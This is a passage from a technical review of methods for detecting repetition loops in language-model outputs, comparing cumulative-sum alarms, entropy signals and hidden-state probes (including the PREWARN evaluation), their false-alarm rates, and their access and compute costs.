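Duan and colleagues use one value of x per sentence. It comes from a linear classifier that they trained to separate the hidden states of looping text from those of normal text. The sum has to stay above the threshold for three to five sentences before it counts as an alarm. They tested this on statement loops in eight reasoning models with greedy decoding:

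| | With the waiting period | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loops with an alarm before the onset | 64% to 76% | 72% to 86% |
| Healthy runs with an alarm | 24% to 34% | 40% to 62% |
| Average lead in tokens | 1,306 to 1,872 | 1,469 to 2,273 |

A lead of more than 1,000 tokens would leave plenty of time to act. But an alarm that goes off in a quarter of healthy runs will also go off before some loops by chance. Duan and colleagues tuned the settings for each model, and about half of their test runs looped, a far larger share than in normal use.

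The false-alarm rates are also strangely high given how the threshold was set. Duan and colleagues set aside 50 healthy runs per model and set h to 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in them. If new healthy runs were similar, only about 2% should exceed that highest sum, and fewer should exceed h. This may be because k was the average score of healthy text. Rises and falls then roughly balance in a healthy run, but the sum can't go below zero, so it tends to climb as the run gets longer. A higher k would prevent this.

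Acting on the early alarm helped only a little. In one test, the software inserted the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer." DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 40 of 50 runs (80%) when the sentence was inserted after three repetitions, and in 44 of 50 (88%) when it was inserted at the early alarm, though the finished runs did not necessarily give the right answer.

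The choice of x matters as much as the way the values are added. One poor choice for detecting loops is the log-probability of the chosen token plus the entropy, ln p + H. In the "So long and thanks for" example, this gives 0.39 if the model writes "all" and −1.32 if it writes "that". Ettifouri and colleagues point out that these values average zero whenever the model samples from its own distribution, whether or not the text is any good. In a loop, p is close to 1 and H is close to 0, so every value is almost zero. On artificial token sequences, an alarm based on this quantity went off in 63% of healthy sequences but only 42% of confident loops.

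Their replacement, which includes a direct measure of repeated text, caught every artificial loop without a false alarm on the healthy sequences. They designed the sequences to illustrate the difference, so the result supports the argument about the signal but doesn't show how well the replacement would work on real text.

### Testing for warnings separately

De Negri and colleagues developed PREWARN, a way of testing monitors that separates three tasks. Response classification, the only one AUROC measures, means deciding whether a finished run failed. Failure detection means raising an alarm once the failure has begun, and early warning means raising it before the failure begins.

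The method chooses each monitor's threshold on one group of runs and tests it on another. For loops, the threshold is the lowest at which at most a chosen share of healthy runs, usually 5%, raises an alarm at any point. The main results are the share of alarms that come before the loop begins and the median distance between the first alarm and the beginning of the loop.

They applied it to Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical reasoning. In the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses ended in a loop, compared with 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's.

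A response counted as a failure only if the loop lasted until the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the limit and quoted the place where any loop began. Human reviewers then checked each of these responses in the test sets. They agreed with 97% to 99% of the loops Claude had found, and kept its onset in 74% of them for Apertus, 92% for Llama and 87% for Mistral. Most corrections were small, but Claude had placed ten of the Apertus onsets 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made some late alarms look early. Only one person read each response, so the rate of agreement between reviewers is unknown.

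The onset of a loop is the first token of the first copy, before any repetition is visible. A program that looks only for repeated text therefore can't detect the loop until the second copy has begun.

### Which monitors gave a warning

De Negri and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score each token from the hidden state at one layer. They trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a repetition loop begins. A "frozen" probe uses the model's own hidden states, while an "adapted" probe uses those of a copy whose lower layers have small trained additions that make the signal easier to read.

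These are the shares of first alarms that came before the onset, counting only looping runs in which the monitor raised an alarm:

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted probe, same layer as the frozen one | 70% | 66% | 31% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat earlier ones | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Low average entropy of recent tokens | 11% | 12% | 8% |
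| Reaching the length limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The frozen probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. Probes can therefore warn of most loops on two of the three models. Mistral may provide too little text before a loop for an early alarm, since half of its loops began within about 400 tokens, compared with about 800 for Apertus and 1,100 for Llama.

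None of the six untrained monitors did much better than random alarms, and the low-entropy monitor did worse. Its median alarm came roughly 500 to 960 tokens after the loop began. This fits what Duan and colleagues saw. Entropy collapses only once the text repeats, and an average over several hundred tokens then takes time to fall.

AUROC does not reflect these differences. The rule that checks only for the length limit has a nearly perfect AUROC, but its alarm comes on the last token. Even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because failing runs are much longer and give a random alarm more chances to go off. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest score in each run, a probe's AUROC stayed the same, but the share of its alarms that came before the onset fell to 1% to 2% at a 1% false-alarm limit. The Fatigue Index's AUROC of 0.976 for repetitive runs is therefore no evidence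 that it gives a warning before the loop starts.

The tests did not include monitors of prompt attention or distance-based drift, so it is unknown whether either can warn of loops at a fixed false-alarm rate. The entropy monitor raised an alarm only for low entropy, but reasoning models seem to write more high-entropy words just before a statement loop. An alarm for rising entropy might work better on those models.

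De Negri and colleagues also did not compare the probes with a simple timer that raises an alarm at a fixed length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, and the probes raised more alarms on healthy responses as the responses got longer. The researchers accept that the probes may rely partly on position. Comparing the probes with an alarm set at the length that only 5% of healthy responses exceed would show how much the hidden states add to a token count.

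The probes also became much less useful when fewer false alarms were allowed. These are the shares of early alarms for the frozen probe:

| Healthy runs allowed to raise an alarm | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| 10% | 75% | 72% | 38% |

On programming and medical prompts from sources not used in training, the frozen probe's figures fell to 46%, 20% and 12%. The threshold was set for alarms on 5% of healthy runs, but fewer than 1% raised one on these prompts, and the figures are close to those in the first row. The probe may therefore still work on new kinds of prompt if the operator sets a new threshold for them.

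An alarm is still useful after a loop has started. On Apertus, the monitor that counted repeated tokens typically raised its alarm about 230 tokens into the loop, which would have run for more than 3,000. Stopping then avoids most of the wasted computation, and the software can delete the repeated text and try again. Ettifouri and colleagues' controller does roughly this by going back a fixed number of tokens. Early warning matters more if the user sees each word immediately or if the model can take actions that are hard to undo.

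### False alarms when loops are rare

Suppose 3% of 1,000 runs end in a loop, about the rate for Apertus, and 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm. The 970 healthy runs then produce about 48 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all 30 loops, only 38% of its alarms are right. The frozen probe raises an alarm before the onset in 66% of loops, which gives about 20 useful warnings for those 48 false alarms.

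With a 1% limit, there would be about 10 false alarms. The probe would still raise an alarm on about 29 of the 30 loops, but only about 13 of those alarms would come before the onset, which is a third of all alarms, counting the false ones. At the rates Duan and colleagues report for their best-performing settings on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 1,000 such runs would produce about 22 early warnings and 233 false alarms.

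Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what the software does after an alarm. Stopping 48 good answers to prevent 20 loops would be a poor trade. Using the alarm to start a closer check for repeated text would do little harm, but that check takes so little compute that it could run all the time.

### Access and cost

The monitors differ in what they need from the model:

| Signal | Access | Extra computation |
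|---|---|---|
| Length, repeated text | The text | Very little |
| Token entropy | Output probabilities | Very little |
| Hidden-state drift, frozen probe | Hidden states | Very little |
| Prompt attention | Attention weights | Slower attention code, or recomputing some weights |
| Adapted probe | The model's weights | A second pass through some of the layers |

Anyone other than the model's provider needs open weights for the last three rows. LoopGuard's detector needs less access. It combines two measures of the recent text, the variety of its words and how well it compresses, with how long the model has been very sure of its next token, which requires only the highest probability at each step. The detector acts only once there are signs that the repetition is persisting.

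Many interfaces that provide probabilities return only those of the most likely tokens, which is enough to put limits on the entropy. Suppose the returned tokens hold 98% of the probability, and the other 2% belongs to an unknown mix of up to 100,000 tokens. That 2% adds at least 0.08 nats to the entropy, if it is all on one token, and at most 0.31, if it is spread evenly over all 100,000. The true entropy is therefore within a range of 0.23 nats. In a loop, the most likely token has almost all the probability, so the range becomes very narrow. This makes top probabilities good enough to detect a loop, but less reliable for measuring the uncertainty that might precede it.

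Attention weights can be hard to get even with an open model. Fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, processes the context in blocks and keeps only running totals, because writing every weight to memory would take too long, so it never has the full set to return. To get them, a developer can switch to slower code or recompute the weights for selected layers. With 32 heads and a context of 4,000 tokens, one layer has 128,000 weights per step, and 32 such layers have about 4 million.

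An adapted probe needs a second pass through the model because its additions must not change the model's output, whereas a frozen probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. The amount of extra computation depends on which layer the probe reads. One of the adapted probes for Llama used 7 of the model's 32 layers, while one for Apertus used 31, which would nearly double the computation per token.

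Either kind also needs labeled failures from the model it will monitor. De Negri and colleagues needed about 17,000 responses from Apertus to collect the 567 loops they trained on.
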